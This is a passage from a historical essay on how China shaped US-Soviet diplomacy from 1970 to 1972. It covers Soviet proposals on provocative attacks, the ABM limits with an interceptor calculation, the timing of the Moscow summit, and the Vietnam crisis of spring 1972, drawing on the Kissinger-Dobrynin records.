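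Kissinger drew much the same distinction when he met Dobrynin on 9 July. In his record of the conversation, published by the State Department, he wrote that technical notification should present no undue problem. But he thought the Soviet note "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts, which would significantly change the postwar international order.

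Although the note was worded generally, its most likely target was China. Besides the superpowers, only Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons by 1970. Britain and France were American allies, while China had fought Soviet troops the year before. Soviet officials also used the word "provocative" for Chinese behaviour on the border, as Dobrynin had in his report of July 1969. If Moscow could apply the word to a border clash as well as to a nuclear attack, the United States risked promising to take the Soviet side in a quarrel it had tried to stay out of.

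There is some case for a more innocent reading, in which Semenov was mainly worried about mistaken identity. The hardest attack to trace would have been a missile fired from a submarine, and Britain already had missile submarines while France was close to having one. A Chinese missile would have come from Chinese territory, and radar might well have shown its origin. If mistaken identity was his concern, his submarine example fitted the American allies better than it fitted China. The proposal would have been no more attractive in Washington, because a promise to join Moscow in punishing Britain or France would have been disastrous for NATO. Mistaken identity also does not explain why anyone would need joint retaliation.

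### Kissinger's answer to Dobrynin

Dobrynin began to retreat almost as soon as Kissinger raised the note on 9 July. He said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted it, that he had doubted it himself, and that the particular clause would not be a sticking point. In Kissinger's paraphrase, the "major political fact" for the Soviet Union was an agreement on provocative attack, and Moscow would not haggle over individual clauses. Later in the conversation Dobrynin repeated that the Soviets would drop any offending clauses, which were not matters of principle.

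These two statements fit together only if Moscow cared more about having an agreement than about its contents. Dobrynin could then give up joint retaliation and still get what his government wanted most. Even a vague agreement would have been useful to Moscow, because China could never have been sure what the superpowers had promised each other in private. A public American signature would also have seemed to confirm China's charge that the two were colluding, and it would have damaged Nixon's attempts to reach Beijing.

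Kissinger did not refuse outright but told Dobrynin that Nixon had read the note with the greatest care and considered its political side the most significant. He said something so important should not be handled within SALT and suggested taking it up at a higher level, meaning a meeting between Nixon and the Soviet leaders, which he wanted to hold that year. Dobrynin evaded the suggestion and offered to discuss the Middle East. When Kissinger later came back to the Vienna wording, Dobrynin said it was not the most crucial aspect. By the end of the conversation, the two men had sketched a summit agenda of SALT, European security and the Middle East, which omitted the "major political fact".

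It is therefore hard to know how far to rely on the phrase. It comes from Kissinger's record, and in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* Kissinger recommended caution about such documents, recalling Dean Acheson's dictum that nobody comes out second best in his own memorandum of conversation. He also noted that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 to 1971 mention China less often than his own do, and with little of the insistent concern that Kissinger recorded for Nixon. He explained that the two men were reporting to different masters in different ways. But he had been telling Nixon that Moscow was worried about China, and he may have listened more closely for remarks that supported this.

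The Soviet paper that reached Kissinger shortly before the meeting gives some support to the lower estimate. In it, Moscow offered an agreement on reducing the danger of nuclear war from "accidental or unsanctioned use" of weapons and did not mention third countries. Kissinger added "provocative attacks" when he summarized the paper. He had some reason to, since Dobrynin told him on 7 July that Semenov had instructions to concentrate on both subjects. Still, if an agreement on provocative attacks had been Moscow's main political aim, it would surely have included the subject in a written message to the president.

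Kissinger's stated objections on 9 July were the change to the postwar order and, more generally, Nixon's unwillingness to separate defensive limits from offensive ones. He did not tell Dobrynin that he was protecting an opening to China, but he would have been unlikely to say so if he were. Prospects for the opening were poor that month, with the Warsaw meetings cancelled. But Nixon tried again in October through Yahya Khan, and a pact with Moscow against provocative acts would have given Zhou a strong reason to ignore him. China was probably part of the reason for the refusal, along with the risk to NATO.

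### What remained in the agreements of 1971 and 1973

The superpowers kept the technical half of Semenov's idea. On 30 September 1971 Rogers and Gromyko signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which the SALT delegations had worked out. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and risk a war between them. Each also promised to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if these could create the same risk, and to announce in advance any test launch of a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.

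A negotiator interviewed for WGBH's *The SALT I negotiations* remembered this agreement as quite important and described it in terms of accidental and unauthorised launches. The word "unexplained" also covered a missile from a third country, at least while its origin was unknown. But the agreement required each government only to tell the other what had happened, not to find the attacker or act against it.

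Moscow returned to the political half in spring 1972, when it proposed that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. The idea seemed different, but it had a similar drawback for Washington. If the promise covered only the two superpowers, the Soviet Union could later attack China knowing that the United States had ruled out a nuclear response. America's European allies had the same worry about a Soviet attack on them, since NATO relied on the threat that the United States would use nuclear weapons first if necessary.

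Kissinger negotiated over the proposal for more than a year, and British officials helped him redraft it. He also discussed it with the Chinese, including Zhou in February 1973. Its meaning had changed a good deal by the time Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. The two governments agreed not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or "other countries" in circumstances that might endanger peace, so a Soviet strike on China would have broken the agreement. If a risk of nuclear war arose, including between other countries, they had to consult urgently and try to avert it. The agreement did not affect alliance obligations or the right of self-defence.

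The agreement fell far short of joint retaliation, but its duty to consult preserved some of what Moscow had wanted in 1970. If China and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, Washington would have to consult Moscow. Neither government had made China the same promise. Kissinger later judged that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive".

Kissinger kept out of a partnership with Moscow against China, but he used Soviet hostility to China in his dealings with Beijing. On 6 July 1973, days after Brezhnev left the United States, Kissinger met the Chinese ambassador, Huang Zhen, and told him what the Soviet leader had said about China. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, judged the account dire, and Kissinger may have meant to make the Chinese a little anxious and more interested in good relations with Washington. It is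 unclear how faithful he was to Brezhnev's words.

### Missile defence against China

China also entered the talks through the argument over ABM systems. American presidents had cited China as a reason to build them since 1967, when Lyndon Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a "thin" system called Sentinel. No affordable defence could stop a full Soviet attack, but a small Chinese force was easier to defend against. When Nixon and Kissinger replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in early 1969, they too wanted a limited defence, according to the National Security Archive, against accidental or small launches from the Soviet Union or from emerging nuclear powers such as China. Safeguard would protect American missile silos in its first phase and extend protection to the cities in its second.

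Besides defending cities against a Chinese attack, Safeguard was a bargaining chip. If Nixon wanted to trade it away, he could not be too firmly convinced that the cities needed it. China also had no missiles that could reach the continental United States in 1970, or in 1972 when Nixon signed the ABM Treaty.

The Soviet Union had a better reason to worry. Chinese missiles of fairly short range could already reach cities in the Soviet Far East. The only Soviet ABM system was around Moscow, thousands of kilometres from the Chinese border, so it could not protect the places most exposed to China.

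The best-known sign that Moscow connected China with SALT is from the talk on the yacht on 10 June 1970. Kissinger sent Nixon his record of the talk five days later, with a covering memorandum saying that Moscow had in mind "limiting ABMs to defense against third country attacks". Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote beside it "very significant! China. Phase II", according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

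Phase II was almost certainly the second phase of Safeguard. Nixon had good reason to find it significant that Moscow might accept ABMs for use against third countries, because the United States might then be able to keep its defence of American cities against China and still reach an arms agreement.

However, Kissinger's covering memorandum misreported Dobrynin's remarks to Nixon. In the full record of the evening, Dobrynin proposed two separate things: a limit on ABM deployment and a general agreement about third-country attacks. The memorandum combined them into a rule about what ABMs would be for. Dobrynin may have meant that as well, but the record does not show him saying it. Nixon's excited note is good evidence that he saw the Chinese angle in SALT by June 1970, but poor evidence that the Soviets offered to permit anti-Chinese defences, because he was reacting to one compressed sentence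 in the memorandum.

The American position was also moving away from Phase II. That same evening, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States wanted to limit ABMs to "national command authority" levels, which meant defending only Washington and Moscow. That would have given up defending every other American city against China.

### Why 100 interceptors could matter against China

The final treaty allowed 100 interceptors at each site. Whether that is many or few depends heavily on the size of the attack.

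Suppose a site protects the capital, each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target warhead, and failures are independent. If an enemy fires 20 single-warhead missiles, the defenders can send five interceptors against each warhead. A warhead gets through only if all five miss, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The expected number of warheads getting through is about 0.05, and there is roughly a 95 per cent chance that none does.

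The United States had 1,710 missile launchers when it signed SALT I. If we again count only one warhead for each, the defenders could fire at no more than 100 warheads, and 1,610 would be left even if every interceptor worked perfectly. The table gives results for forces of different sizes, using the 70 per cent figure.

| Warheads aimed at the capital | Interceptors available for each | Warheads expected to get through |
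|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 |
| 171 | fewer than 1 | 101 |
| 1,710 | fewer than 1 | 1,640 |

The fourth row is the important one for deterrence between the superpowers. It shows a case in which a Soviet surprise attack has destroyed nine tenths of the American missiles and the United States fires all the rest at Moscow. About 100 warheads would still arrive, so the defence could not have given Soviet leaders any confidence that they would survive a war they had started. MIRVs made the defence even less effective.

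The 20 Chinese missiles and the 70 per cent success rate are assumptions, and the result for a small force depends heavily on both. For example, if China added 80 convincing decoys to its 20 warheads, the defenders would have only one interceptor for each object, and six warheads would get through. If the site's radar failed, all 20 warheads might get through. The result for a superpower's force depends much less on these assumptions, because the defenders run out of interceptors.

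The calculation also assumes that China would attack the one defended city. China could instead threaten the United States or the Soviet Union by targeting another city. New York, for example, is more than 300 kilometres from Washington, outside the treaty's 150-kilometre radius for an ABM site. The 100 interceptors might protect a capital, and perhaps the leaders in it, from a small or accidental attack, but they could not protect the whole country from China.

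### Whether China made low limits easier to accept

China's small nuclear force was part of the reason a low limit on ABMs was easier to justify at home than a complete ban. A government that gave up every interceptor would have had no defense against a single stray missile or a small attack on its capital. A limit of 100 interceptors kept a little of this protection while leaving the other superpower's missiles able to get through.

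A low ABM limit was still a sacrifice if either government had seriously planned to defend its population against China. Soviet behaviour in summer 1970 suggests that the Soviet government had no such plan. The paper that Dobrynin gave Kissinger took the American proposal for two sites, Moscow and Washington, as a basis for agreement. According to the State Department's record, on 9 July Dobrynin pointed Kissinger to its statement that the remaining details could be settled "without difficulty", and called this very significant. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri only sixteen months earlier. If the Soviet leaders had wanted a large ABM system against China, the proposal would have been much harder to accept, because it left Vladivostok and Khabarovsk without any missile defence.

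The Soviets may have hoped that an agreement on provocative attack would make up for the missile defence they were giving up. Dobrynin had offered the agreement and an ABM limit together on the yacht, which made sense because the Soviet Union would have given up interceptors that might stop a Chinese missile and gained American help in preventing or punishing the launch. But Moscow did not insist on the exchange. In December 1970 it formally proposed an ABM agreement as the first step in SALT and left offensive weapons for later, as Garrity and Mahan recount. By then it had known for months that Washington did not want the provocative-attack clause, so it evidently thought an ABM limit was worth having without it.

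The second phase of Safeguard gave Nixon a real objection, at least on paper, to low limits on missile defenses. He could have argued that no agreement with Moscow justified leaving Los Angeles open to Chinese missiles. But Nixon's negotiators had already offered to accept such limits by the summer of 1970, a year before Kissinger went to Beijing, so better relations with China cannot have been the reason for the offer. They may have made the offer easier to stand by, because after Nixon met Mao it would have been awkward to tell Congress that the country needed an expensive defense against China.

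The Soviet Union used its ABM allowance to keep its system around Moscow, which had some value against a small Chinese attack. The United States never built the site it was allowed at Washington. It completed only the one in North Dakota, which protected ICBM silos, so no American city had a missile defence against China. By then the anti-Chinese case for ABMs had clearly lost whatever influence it had had on American policy. China probably made little difference to the level of the limits, beyond helping to keep it above zero.

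The limits had a larger effect on China than China had on the negotiations. With nationwide defences banned in both countries, a force of 20 missiles could threaten almost any Soviet or American city, and China would not need to build hundreds more to get past the interceptors. The Chinese press barely covered the Moscow summit, and Chinese officials privately called the agreements "meaningless", according to a CIA assessment. The Soviets avoided implying that the agreements were aimed at any third party. CIA analysts thought the Chinese were probably worried that the summit would relax Western vigilance towards Moscow and make it harder for Beijing to play on European fears of the Soviet Union.

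## How the opening to China affected the date of the Moscow summit

From April 1970 to July 1971, Nixon and Kissinger tried to arrange a summit with the Soviet leaders and failed. On 15 July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, and within four weeks Moscow had agreed to receive him too. Kissinger relies on this contrast in his foreword to the published exchanges with Dobrynin, where he writes that relations, including the summit, then "moved forward rapidly". But Moscow had been holding back the summit because of a long dispute over Berlin, which negotiators also settled that August.

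### Fifteen months without a date

The idea of a summit went back to the start of Nixon's presidency. According to Dobrynin's report to the Politburo, Kissinger told him in July 1969 that Nixon would prefer regular meetings, perhaps one a year, to a single grand occasion that raised hopes and then disappointed them.

Nixon and Kissinger later gave different accounts of which side took the lead in seeking a summit in April 1970. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the Americans had made "an unending series of overtures" since that month. Nixon told congressional leaders that the Soviets had begun exploring a meeting then and that he had thought it premature, according to *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972*, a volume of the official record of US foreign policy. Neither account is impartial, since Kissinger was complaining to a Soviet ambassador and Nixon was explaining a success to Congress.

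By the end of 1970, the Americans were waiting for Moscow to answer a summit proposal. On 22 December, Kissinger complained that it had gone unanswered for six weeks. Dobrynin replied that his government had never understood that the proposal was concrete. In the State Department's published record, Kissinger calls this "patently absurd", because Dobrynin had himself brought back an answer from Moscow. However, Dobrynin said that a meeting in September 1971 would make sense if SALT had made some progress by then.

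The Soviets had reason to think that Nixon needed the summit more than they did. Two days after that lunch, Kissinger hinted by telephone that Moscow should not give high-level meetings to Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic candidate for president. According to the National Security Archive, Dobrynin advised his government to grant Muskie such meetings, because they could help put pressure on Nixon. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin that the election would take up 1972, so "all that realistically remains is just 1971". He presumably meant to hurry Moscow, but he also told the Soviets that Nixon had a deadline.

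The opening to China gave Nixon another reason to want a Moscow summit. Several former ambassadors, including George Kennan and Llewellyn Thompson, had warned him that the opening risked war with the Soviet Union. Nixon disagreed but, according to Kissinger, hoped a summit would soften the Soviet reaction.

### Why Moscow wanted Berlin first

West Berlin could be reached by road or rail only through East Germany. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a Soviet guarantee of access to the city, and any settlement required American consent. Moscow wanted an agreement because, until the four powers settled access to Berlin, the West German parliament would not ratify the two treaties that Chancellor Willy Brandt had signed with the Soviet Union and Poland.

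The Soviet leaders therefore made a summit conditional on progress over Berlin. Kissinger calls this "reverse linkage" because it used his own method against him. In his memoirs, Dobrynin attributes the idea to Gromyko.

Dobrynin described the bargain from the Soviet side in a cable of 14 February 1971. He thought Nixon mainly wanted a summit with a SALT agreement ready to sign, and that the White House cared much less about Berlin. In his view, Nixon would find it harder to get Soviet consent to a summit if he obstructed the Berlin talks, but settling too quickly would give away a "kind of guarantee of a summit". Dobrynin wrote this for his own ministry, five months before anyone in Moscow knew that Kissinger was going to Beijing. The cable is therefore good evidence that Berlin was a real condition for the summit and not an excuse Soviet diplomats thought of later.

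### The SALT understanding of May 1971

The joint announcement of 20 May 1971, which coupled ABM limits with limits on offensive weapons, was the first big result of the back channel, but it left much unclear. On 21 June Dobrynin handed Kissinger a list of discrepancies between the English and Russian texts of the letters behind it. He also asked the Americans to spend the first two or three weeks of the next round on ABMs alone, to avoid a "major bureaucratic difficulty" in Moscow. When Kissinger passed this on, Smith told him there was no chance of discussing defensive weapons without offensive ones, according to the State Department's notes on the meeting.

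In September Kissinger and Dobrynin were still arguing about whether the understanding covered submarine-launched missiles. Dobrynin said they had agreed to leave submarines out at that stage, and Kissinger admitted that Dobrynin had a point. The National Security Archive blames this on secrecy, since Dobrynin could consult experts in his ministry while Kissinger kept the State Department's experts uninformed.

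The understanding came eight weeks before the China announcement, so the announcement could not have caused it. Most of the bargaining took place even earlier. Moscow had agreed in principle in February and accepted the outline in late April.

Earlier signs of contact between Washington and Beijing could have influenced that last step. The American table tennis team visited China in April, and Nixon publicly expressed interest in going there, but the more important messages were secret. According to *Kissinger's secret trip to china*, a commentary on the declassified documents, Zhou's reply to a December message from the White House reached Kissinger on 27 April, just as he was about to try another intermediary. In his *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai* of 10 May, Nixon proposed that Kissinger meet Zhou on Chinese soil, preferably within easy flying distance of Pakistan.

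Perhaps the table tennis made the Soviet leaders slightly more willing to approve an outline they had accepted in principle two months before. Their handling of the summit suggests that it had little other effect. If they had been seriously alarmed about China that spring, agreeing to meet Nixon would have been an easy way to maintain good relations with him, but they kept avoiding it until July.

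It is also unclear how far Washington was using China as a lever at this stage. *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"*, a chapter in Richard Moss's history of the back channel, finds that American officials began to talk of playing the two powers off against each other only after April and May 1971. But William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote in his memoirs that Kissinger planned in January to settle Berlin and break the SALT deadlock while "signaling strongly to China" (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*). Nixon's tapes cannot settle the question, because he started recording only in mid-February. The two accounts are compatible, since Kissinger could have pursued both openings at once before he thought of using one to speed up the other.

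### The September offer and the July reply

By June 1971 Kissinger was arranging summits in both Beijing and Moscow, and each government knew only about its own. At Camp David he had told Dobrynin that Nixon wanted to visit Moscow in September, and that the only alternative was the following spring. On 21 June he asked for an answer by the end of the next week and said that otherwise they should call off the whole project. Dobrynin protested that he had already told Moscow a date between March and May was possible, and that withdrawing it would look like "a profound reversal". Ninety minutes later Kissinger telephoned to say that the spring dates could stand.

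Kissinger explained his reasoning to Nixon the next day, in a conversation that the Office of the Historian transcribed from the White House tapes. He thought that if he had insisted on a September summit or none, and the Soviets had agreed, it would have been brutal for the Americans then to "kick them in the teeth with the Chinese". He was also beginning to think that it might be better to go to Beijing that year and Moscow the next. H.R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, preferred a Moscow visit in 1971 with a Beijing visit already fixed for 1972. Nixon told Kissinger that he had been totally honest with the Soviets, but this was not really true.

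Kissinger was slowing the Berlin talks at the same time. The American ambassador in Bonn, Kenneth Rush, was negotiating privately with his Soviet counterpart, Valentin Falin, and with Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser. They were to agree among themselves and then steer the official four-power talks to the same result. On 28 June Kissinger told Rush, without saying why, that it was "imperative" not to reach a final agreement until after 15 July. Rush was puzzled but obeyed. Kissinger later suggested that Rush use the Asian trip as an excuse and say he was having difficulty getting instructions.

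In a passage from his memoirs that the State Department quotes, Kissinger says he delayed the Berlin talks "once it became clear that there would be no summit in September", so that the Soviets would have something to lose if they considered answering the China announcement with a new crisis. That motive is plausible, but the timing he gives does not fit the dates. He gave Rush the order a week before the Soviets answered about the summit. On 22 June he had already told Nixon that he had arranged to prolong the talks through July and August, and Nixon had replied that this would cover Kissinger's trip.

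Kissinger was demanding a quick answer on the summit while holding back the Berlin agreement that Moscow wanted before it would answer. The opening to China may therefore have made a September summit slightly less likely even before the Soviets had heard of it. The effect was probably small, since a September summit would have needed a Soviet decision in early July, and the Berlin talks still had difficult questions to settle.

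The Soviet answer came on 5 July, when Kissinger was already travelling in Asia, and he took it as a rejection. By his account, it offered November or December, although he had told Dobrynin that both months were highly inconvenient, and it did not make clear whether the two governments should fix a date at all.

In a *Backchannel Message* to his deputy, Alexander Haig, Kissinger blamed the Soviet refusal largely on Nixon's troubles at home, where Congress was restive and the press was publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He also thought the refusal made his mission to Beijing easier, and that a later visit to Moscow could take place "in better psychological circumstances". He asked Haig not to let anyone "throw things overboard out of pique".

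Haig answered on 7 July in a coded message, the *Memo to Henry A. Kissinger from Haig*. Nixon agreed about the better circumstances but did not accept the domestic explanation. He thought the Soviets had calculated that they would gain more from further pressure than from a summit. He now preferred to visit Beijing in September, the month he had just offered to Moscow, partly because an early visit would affect the Soviets most.

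### The secret trip and the announcement

Kissinger flew to Beijing from Pakistan and spent seventeen hours in talks and informal conversation with Zhou Enlai. Marshal Ye Jianying, a member of China's Politburo and its military commission, also attended. In his *Memorandum* to Nixon of 14 July, Kissinger mentions another four hours with two Chinese diplomats, Huang Hua and Zhang Wenjin, mostly spent drafting a communiqué.

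On 11 July Kissinger reported that the talks had been "the most intense, important, and far reaching" of his time in the White House. According to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, the Chinese had agreed to receive Nixon "before May 1972", and the two governments would announce the visit on 15 July.

Dobrynin sent Moscow his analysis two days after the announcement. He expected Washington and Beijing to use their new relationship to put pressure on the Soviet Union. He advised his government to keep its current policy towards the United States, but to give Washington no reason to think that Moscow "might make concessions under the influence of the 'Chinese' factor". His advice allowed for a summit, as long as Moscow did not seem to be agreeing to it out of fear.

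### The meeting of 19 July

Kissinger invited Dobrynin to the White House on 19 July to see how he had taken the news. According to Kissinger's record, as published by the State Department, Dobrynin was "totally insecure" for the first time since the two had met. Kissinger began by complaining that the Soviet response to Nixon's overtures had been "grudging and petty" and that the reply of 5 July had been one more evasion.

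Dobrynin protested that his leaders very much wanted to meet Nixon. He said September had not seemed possible and November was the earliest they could manage. They would surely agree to another date, he said, but they did not know whether the Beijing visit had now ruled out a summit. He asked whether Nixon would be willing to come to Moscow before going to Beijing.

Kissinger refused, saying that Nixon should make the visits in the order the governments announced them. Dobrynin then asked whether they could at least announce the Moscow meeting before Nixon went to Beijing. Kissinger consulted Nixon and telephoned at seven that evening to agree, provided Washington and Beijing had first set the date of the China trip.

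Kissinger also offered Dobrynin some reassurance. He said that the United States could do nothing to help China against the Soviet Union, that the Chinese had hardly mentioned the Soviets, and that they seemed to fear Japan most. He was ready to conclude the agreement on accidental war separately, and perhaps to approve $175 million of American business with a Soviet truck plant on the Kama River. Two days later, an American general told the Chinese ambassador in Paris what Kissinger had said to Dobrynin about the Beijing talks.

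As they parted, Dobrynin asked how the Soviet decision on the summit had affected the trip. Kissinger said he had always intended to go to China, but that if Moscow had accepted September, "we would have stalled a Chinese summit until much later". Dobrynin said he wished he had had some warning, because "it might have affected our decision". Kissinger answered that he could not have risked the secrecy of the trip.

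The tape of 22 June partly supports Kissinger's account. Haldeman had talked of combining Moscow in 1971 with Beijing in 1972, so if the Soviets had accepted a September summit, Nixon would probably have gone to Moscow first. But Kissinger would still have made his own trip, which he had arranged before the Soviets answered, and his remark about kicking them in the teeth suggests that he expected to surprise them either way. He also had an obvious motive on 19 July for making Moscow regret its delay. Nixon later told congressional leaders that going to Moscow first would have "blown" the Chinese trip. If he was right, the Soviet leaders unknowingly missed a chance to disrupt the opening to China.

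### Two records of Soviet worry

Most of the evidence that Moscow was anxious about China comes from Kissinger's records, and Dobrynin's reports contain much less of it. One explanation is that the two men reported to different governments. Kissinger suggests another in his foreword, that there "may well have been a separate reporting channel on Chinese issues".

He offers no evidence for such a channel, and Dobrynin plainly did report on China through the ordinary one. Dobrynin discussed China in his account of his first private meeting with Kissinger in February 1969, in a long passage of his July 1969 report, and in his cable of 17 July 1971 to the Foreign Ministry. A second channel might also have existed, but that would not explain why Dobrynin sent some of his most important remarks about China through the ordinary one.

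The two men's records of 19 July suggest a simpler explanation. Kissinger wrote that Dobrynin asked for a briefing on the Beijing talks, but Dobrynin wrote that Kissinger raised them himself because he was "impatiently waiting for me to ask many questions". In the report of July 1969, too, Kissinger introduces China and does most of the talking about it. Neither man had much reason to portray himself as the eager one. Dobrynin had just advised Moscow to show no sign of weakness over China, so he was unlikely to report showing any himself. In his memoirs he admits feeling that the Americans and Chinese had "outplayed" his side, but says he hid this from Kissinger.

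Kissinger's records have their own bias. After a meeting in September 1970, he wrote that he had warned Dobrynin of a "turning point" and a "hard route". Dobrynin's accounts are usually fuller, but his record of this meeting contains neither phrase. The National Security Archive suggests that Kissinger may have added tough language to please Nixon. He could have exaggerated Soviet nervousness for the same reason, since it showed that the China policy was working.

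Still, Kissinger did not invent the worry. In October 1969 Dobrynin read Nixon a statement from the Soviet leadership that listed China among its grievances, and his cable of 17 July 1971 shows real concern. But Kissinger is the only source for the claim that Dobrynin lost his composure, so the case for a Chinese effect on the summit should not depend on it.

### From the invitation to the announcement

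On 29 July Dobrynin told Kissinger that it was a pity the Beijing trip had intervened. According to the State Department, he was certain that Moscow would have issued an invitation within five days of a preliminary agreement on Berlin. Kissinger replied that the Soviets had spoiled things with constant small pressures.

The Soviets still invited Nixon to Moscow, in a note that Dobrynin gave Kissinger on 10 August. Haldeman wrote in his diary the next day that Kissinger had "got confirmation of the Soviet Summit". The entry, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Between Beijing and Moscow*, already gives 25 February as the date of Nixon's trip to China and 22 May as the date of his trip to Moscow.

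The Berlin talks ended a week later. On 17 August Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that Rush was departing from what the two sides had agreed in private. The same day Bahr sent Kissinger a message that began "No more worries. Relax!" According to the State Department, Rush reported that a formula worked out on 15 August had broken the impasse. The four powers signed the agreement in early September.

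On 30 August a Soviet diplomat delivered two notes to Haig, one on the summit and one on SALT. Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger in California and started with SALT, but Kissinger interrupted to ask for the summit note first. Moscow had accepted 22 May for the summit. They then haggled over the wording and date of the announcement. Kissinger disliked the Soviet phrase "it has been agreed upon" because it made Nixon look as if he had asked to come. He rejected 10 October because it would miss the news magazines, and he worried that the Soviet president, Podgorny, might make a violently anti-American speech in Hanoi just beforehand. Nixon offered 6, 7 or, as a last choice, 12 October, and Moscow chose the 12th.

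The SALT note proposed that each country defend its capital, and that the United States also keep its ABM installations at one ICBM base while the Soviet Union defended an equal number of silos. "Two sites from both sides," Dobrynin explained, according to the State Department. This was close to what the ABM Treaty allowed nine months later. Dobrynin called the offer a gesture, but nothing in the exchange connects it with the China announcement six weeks earlier. The delegations had been meeting in Helsinki since 8 July, the Soviets sent the offer separately from the note on the summit, and it gave both countries the same right to a second site.

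### Berlin or Beijing

Kissinger delayed progress on Berlin until after 15 July, so the two most likely causes of the Soviet invitation, that progress and the opening to China, fell within the same few weeks. The order of events does not separate their effects. The invitation could still have been a response to progress on Berlin, even though Moscow sent it five days before the formula that broke the formal deadlock. Dobrynin had spoken only of a preliminary agreement, and his complaint of 17 August shows that the private negotiators had reached one of some kind.

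Dobrynin's claim of 29 July is weak evidence by itself, because twelve days earlier he had advised Moscow not to seem to be giving way because of China, and crediting Berlin was a natural way to follow that advice. His February cable is much stronger evidence, because he had no such motive when he wrote it. Nixon also told congressional leaders that Berlin was the most important progress behind the summit, but he was very unlikely to tell them that he had frightened the Soviets with China.

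Kissinger said nearly the same thing to the White House staff on 12 October. He told them that before 15 July the Soviets "thought they had us on the ropes", and that the China announcement had had an effect. He was not entirely candid that morning, since he also told them that the summit had gone through State Department channels. The better evidence for his view is that the Soviets accepted a summit after Nixon's visit to China. Dobrynin had asked for the Moscow summit to come first, Kissinger had refused, and three weeks later the Soviets invited Nixon anyway. If they had cared only about Berlin, they could have made him wait.

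The dates that each side proposed show what the opening to China could have changed.

| When | Proposal for the Moscow summit |
|---|---|
| December 1970 | Dobrynin suggests September 1971, given progress in SALT |
| June 1971 | Kissinger prefers September 1971, with March to May 1972 as the alternative |
| 5 July 1971 | Moscow suggests November or December 1971 |
| 19 July 1971 | Dobrynin asks for a visit before Beijing; Kissinger refuses |
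| 30 August 1971 | Moscow accepts 22 May 1972 |

Nixon told the congressional leaders that the Soviets had also proposed July 1972, which was too close to the party conventions. The agreed date was within the range Kissinger had offered in June, before the secret trip, and about six months later than the one Moscow had suggested on 5 July. If that suggestion was serious, the opening to China delayed the summit, because Nixon insisted on visiting Beijing first.

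The announcement of Nixon's trip to China more likely hastened the Soviet commitment to a summit than the summit itself. Under the timetable Kissinger gave Dobrynin on 21 June, the private negotiators would finish the Berlin talks by the end of July. If Moscow had then issued the invitation within Dobrynin's five days, it would have come in early August, almost exactly when it did. If Nixon was right that the Soviets meant to keep pressing him for concessions, the announcement may have saved him several months. A Berlin agreement was probably Moscow's condition for a summit, and the opening to China made it riskier for Moscow to ask for anything more.

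Setting the date also gave SALT a deadline. On 12 October, Nixon's aide Charles Colson asked whether people would take the announcement as a sign of delay in the arms talks. Kissinger told him to assume the opposite, because the leaders would expect to have an agreement by the time they met.

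## Why the summit survived the Vietnam crisis of spring 1972

When North Vietnam launched a massive offensive against the South on 30 March 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev had a date for their summit and most of an arms agreement to sign there. Nixon responded to the offensive by bombing Hanoi and Haiphong in April and mining the North's harbours in May. Both governments considered calling off the summit.

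China was part of the reason the Soviets went ahead, though probably not the most pressing part. In the days after the mining, they were also waiting for a vote in the West German parliament, and a quarrel with Nixon could have lost it.

### Nixon in Beijing

Nixon visited China from 21 to 28 February. Mao received him on the first day, left practical matters to Zhou Enlai, and told him that the Chinese liked rightists and had "voted" for him in 1968, as the historian Sergey Radchenko recounts in ChinaTalk's *The Soviet Cold War Machine*. Much of the hard bargaining was about Taiwan. Kissinger resisted the phrase "final withdrawal" because it would look as if the administration had conceded too much, according to the Office of the Historian.

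In the communiqué that closed the visit, both governments declared that they opposed any country's efforts to establish "hegemony" in Asia and the Pacific, and Moscow could easily guess that the Chinese meant the Soviet Union. The communiqué did not commit either country to help the other against the Soviets. At a banquet near the end of the trip, Nixon said in a toast that the United States and China held the future of the world in their hands.

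The Soviets also wanted to know what the Americans and Chinese had said in private, and on 9 March Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether they had discussed the Soviet forces along the Chinese border. According to the State Department, Kissinger told Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, about the Soviet concern five days later. When he saw Brezhnev in April, Kissinger falsely assured him that there had been no military discussions in Beijing. American records declassified much later show that he had briefed Marshal Ye Jianying on Soviet deployments during Nixon's visit.

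### Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow

On 16 April American bombers attacking the Hanoi and Haiphong area accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation. Four days later Kissinger arrived in Moscow for secret talks, and Brezhnev told him that he had personally sponsored the early visit. The damaged ships would have given the Soviet leaders a reason to break off preparations for the summit if they had wanted one.

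Kissinger himself put the summit in doubt at his first meeting with Brezhnev, on 21 April. According to the State Department's record, he told Brezhnev that North Vietnam was fighting almost entirely with Soviet equipment, and that another 69,000 Americans could become prisoners if the South Vietnamese army collapsed. He said the United States would leave within months of an agreement but would not install Hanoi's government in Saigon. He warned that if the offensive continued, the United States would either take steps that threatened the summit or arrive there without the freedom to agree to anything important.

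Brezhnev had little to offer on Vietnam. He read out a cable that had arrived from Hanoi that morning, in which the North Vietnamese refused to meet Kissinger in Moscow. They proposed a formal session in Paris on 27 April and a private one on 6 May. Kissinger said 2 May was the latest useful date. Brezhnev thought a procedural dispute should not stand in the way, but he would not say whether Hanoi's negotiator had the authority to settle anything.

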